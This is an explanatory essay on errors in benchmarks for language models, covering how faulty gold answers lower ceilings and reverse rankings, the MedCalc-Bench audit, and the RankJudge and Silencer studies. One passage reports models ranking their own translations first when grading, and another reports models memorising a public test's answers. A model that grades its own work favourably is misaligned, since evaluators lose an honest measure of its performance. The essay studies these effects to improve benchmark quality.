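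A reviewer who sees only the passage can confirm that an answer is faithful to it, but not that the answer is true, so the "60 days" item from the grant handbook and the Fort Necessity item would normally pass. A specialist may notice such errors from memory, as the medical annotators could, but the result then depends on what each reviewer knows.

The difference between an answer that is faithful to its source and one that is true is smaller for PubHealthBench, because the correct answer to each question is what British guidance recommends. Even so, another document may contain an exception to a section's advice, and the vision model may have misread a number in a PDF.

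A builder can combine the quick method with the slow one. Reviewers could check 800 random items against their passages in about 27 hours, at two minutes each. An expert could then solve a random 100 of those items, whether or not they had passed, with access to the complete documents. This would take about 40 hours at FLAME's pace. Any faults the expert found in items that had passed would show what the quick check misses. The 100 items would include too few faulty ones to give more than a rough measure of the quick check's sensitivity, but they would reveal whether it was missing a common kind of error.

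## What the remaining errors do to benchmark scores

Once a builder has an estimate of the residual error rate, simple arithmetic shows how much it can distort the scores. If a share *e* of the items is faulty, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on sound items + *e* × match rate on faulty items.

The match rate is how often a model gives the gold answer to a faulty item. A model can match by luck, for instance when it picks one of two equally good options, or because it makes the same mistake as the generator.

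Under the formula, faulty gold answers keep the ceiling below 100%. With an error rate of 5.5%, a model that answers every sound item correctly scores 94.5% if it never matches a faulty gold answer and about 97% if it matches half of them. The PubHealthBench paper estimates a ceiling of about 97% for its benchmark, where models matched about 60% of the gold answers on invalid questions.

### Why the same error rate matters more for strong models

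The table shows three models on a benchmark with an error rate of 5.5%. Each model matches 30% of the faulty gold answers.

| Accuracy on sound items | Measured accuracy | Share of "wrong" answers that come from faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.4% | 9% |
| 90% | 86.7% | 29% |
| 98% | 94.3% | 67% |

The faulty items lower every model's score by the same 3.85 points. This is small compared with what the weakest model loses through real mistakes, but it is most of the gap between the strongest model's score and a perfect score.

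Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older, nearly solved benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faults in the benchmark caused more than half of the models' apparent failures.

The other failures were real mistakes by the models, though they are easy to dismiss as more noise. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to identify what "it" referred to.

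### How errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A gets 97% of the sound items right and model B gets 98%. A shares many of the generator's mistakes, so it matches 90% of the faulty gold answers, while B matches 30%. With an error rate of 5.5%, their scores are

A: 0.945 × 97% + 0.055 × 90% = 96.6%

B: 0.945 × 98% + 0.055 × 30% = 94.3%.

B is the better model, but A appears to be more than two points ahead. If both had matched 30%, A would have scored 93.3% and the order would have been correct.

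In general, the worse model overtakes the better one when the error rate *e* times the difference in match rates exceeds (1 − *e*) times the difference in accuracy on sound items. With the match rates above, an error rate of 1.7% would be enough. But an error rate of 5.5% can't reverse the order of two models that are more than about 5.8 points apart on sound items, even if one matches every faulty gold answer and the other matches none. Errors therefore threaten the order of the top few models more than the order of a wide field.

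The effect on the ranking also depends on the source of the errors. If a generator fills in "90 days" from memory, the same model may well give that answer again when tested without the manual, and be marked correct. But hardly any model would answer "106 cells" to a question whose true answer is 10⁶, so that error lowers all models' scores by about the same amount.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the advantage a model has on a benchmark it wrote. Seven models each wrote benchmarks, and all seven took them. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average for a group of models on the same test, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics benchmark than on the human-written test, and 0.058 higher on its own language-understanding benchmark.

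Each model also wrote its own answer key for human-written questions, to isolate the effect of wrong answers. This alone raised the ratio by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Correct keys would all be the same, so the increase must come from wrong answers that the model repeated when it took the test. The models' choice of topics and wording had much smaller effects.

A short proof shows why such an advantage is to be expected. Let *pᵢ*(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question, and let there be *T* models. Compare how often models match their own key, on average, with how often they match a key from a model picked at random. The difference is

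(1 / 2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ*y* (*pᵢ*(*y*) − *pⱼ*(*y*))².

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer in the same way.

The effect is probably smaller in a pipeline that works from documents. Yuan and colleagues' generators had only a description of the task and no source text, and a judge model rated just 88% of their mathematics answers correct.

When Yuan and colleagues had several generator models check and reword each other's items and then combined the benchmarks, the average advantage fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the average correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The errors no longer favoured one model, but most of them remained, as the share of correct mathematics answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

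A model can also favour itself when there is no answer key. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation, mostly in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and grade all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first when the results were averaged over four languages. The bias was smaller when independent software did the grading. The simplest precaution is to leave the model that wrote the benchmark out of the ranking.

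### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used medical benchmark with a much higher error rate than 5.5%. In each item, a model has to work out a standard medical score, such as one that estimates the risk of hospital readmission, from a patient's case history in a published paper. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik et al., 2025) audited the 1,047 test items in the original version of MedCalc-Bench.

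To make the answer key, GPT-3.5 matched case histories to scores, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values, and scripts written by the benchmark's builders calculated the results. The builders also reviewed the test items by hand.

Errors occurred at every step. One item requires a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. In another, GPT-4 apparently recorded the patient's haemoglobin as albumin, giving an albumin level that no living person could have. One script counted part of a coma score twice.

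Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each gold answer five times, with access to web search. It flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs. The same model then recalculated the scores without seeing the gold answers. Its runs agreed closely enough to produce new answers for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. The model classified another 66 scores as impossible to calculate, bringing the total to 27.3% of the test. The two rates are close, but both came from the same model and may reflect the same errors.

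Physicians reviewed only a small share of the items. One checked seven of the flagged answers and agreed that all were wrong. Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed items, in most cases without seeing the original or recalculated answer. Their results matched 37 of the recalculated answers and 10 of the originals.

If those 50 were typical of the 286 disputed items, about 229 of the original answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test. The researchers picked items with large disagreements, so the share of wrong answers among all the disputed items may be lower. The estimate also assumes that every undisputed answer is correct, which could make it too low.

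Some items have more than one defensible answer. Many case histories cover weeks of treatment, but the question doesn't say which day it refers to. Guidelines also change. Older American guidance on comparing opioid doses multiplied high doses of methadone by 12, while the current figure is 4.7, so the result for a patient taking 70 mg a day could be 840 or 329.

Correcting the answers raised the scores of four leading models from early 2026 by 16 to 23 points. With the original answers, they scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items. A model that always gave the corrected answer would have scored only about 68%, because the original and corrected answers agree on just 601 items. The four models were therefore already close to the ceiling, although their original scores suggest that they failed about a third of the items. Some of the improvement may come from mistakes that the four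 models share with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced most of the corrected answers.

The faulty version probably also affected published results. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.4% on MedCalc-Bench. When Ye and colleagues ran the model, it scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a later one, so they think Anthropic used the original. The later version replaced about 70% of the test items, so the difference between their two scores isn't purely an effect of correcting errors.

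Training on wrong answers can also leave a model less accurate than it would otherwise be. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 items the physicians had worked out. The copy trained on the original answers reached 38.4%, and the other reached 51.9%.

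The 13.5-point gap overstates the typical effect because it comes from items chosen for their disputed answers. The gap on all 887 items was 8.7 points, but these were scored against the recalculated answers, which favours the copy trained on answers of the same kind. On other medical tests, including later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the gap was about 1 point.

### Why the hardest items are often faulty

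Keeping only the items that a strong model fails raises the share of faulty items, and this effect grows as models improve. A stronger model fails fewer sound items but may still fail most of the faulty ones. With the figures in the first table, 29% of the items kept would be faulty if the selecting model answers 90% of the sound items correctly, and 67% would be faulty if it answers 98% correctly.

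*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a generated test for judge models. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about a source document and put one deliberate flaw in one conversation of each pair. A judge's verdict was correct only if it identified the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The researchers gave each judge and each pair a strength *θ*, with the probability of a correct verdict equal to *θ*(judge) / (*θ*(judge) + *θ*(pair)). Even strong judges tend to get pairs with a high *θ* wrong.

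The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among the hardest. They therefore dropped the hardest 5% of pairs from the benchmark.

The checking method probably exaggerated the link between difficulty and faults. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, started with the pairs that most judges had missed, and skimmed those on which the judges agreed with the key. They would have found more faults among the hard pairs even if the faults had been evenly spread. The paper also describes the 120 pairs as a random sample in one place and as drawn from the part suspected of being noisy in another, so the 14% may be too high for the benchmark as a whole.

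A small model trained on pairs from the hardest fifth did less than half as well as one trained on pairs from the easiest 60%. This is some further evidence of bad labels among the hardest pairs, but a small model may also learn less from hard examples even when their labels are correct.

Putting the hardest 5% back barely changed the ranking of the 21 judges (the rank correlation was at least 0.997). The ranking changed more when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer of the pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. Tang and colleagues did not test whether shared mistakes caused the shift, and another possible cause is that a model finds its own style of writing easier to judge.

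### Errors in human-written tests

Generated benchmarks should be compared with the human-written ones they replace, which also contain many errors. For MMLU, the estimated error rate is about 6.5%. The table lists some faults that Vendrow and colleagues found in samples from other tests and one MMLU subject.

| Test | Questions sampled | Badly written questions | Wrong gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
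| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP, simpler school mathematics | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, questions about passages | 750 | 193 | 16 |

These counts are minimums, because the researchers did not inspect questions that every model answered "correctly". The GSM8K faults make up 9% of the sample, although the paper's text gives the rate as 5%.

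The three passage-based tests are the closest human equivalent of a document-based pipeline, and 28% of their sampled questions had a fault. Many were open-ended questions with too many acceptable answers to list. Others made little sense as questions, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which someone made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. Only about 2% had a wrong gold answer that the researchers could correct.

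By these standards, PubHealthBench's 5.5% is quite good, and even the 19.7% that annotators flagged in the medical textbook benchmark is not unusual. The comparison is rough because each group of reviewers defined faults differently. MedCalc-Bench has a higher rate of wrong answers than the human-written tests. Physicians rejected 40 of a sample of 50 original answers, and those 40 alone make up nearly 4% of the whole test.

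Faulty human-written questions can also distort comparisons between models. Gema and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on MMLU's virology questions and Llama 3.1 405B scored 57%. On the sound questions alone, Claude scored 91% and Llama 93%. This reversal is weak evidence about which model is better, since only 43 questions were sound and the models were one question apart. The rise of more than 30 points for both models is much stronger evidence that the faulty questions lowered their scores.

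Models can also memorise a public test's published answers, including the wrong ones. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened with MMLU, because some models did at least as well on its faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones. A newly generated test mostly avoids this problem.
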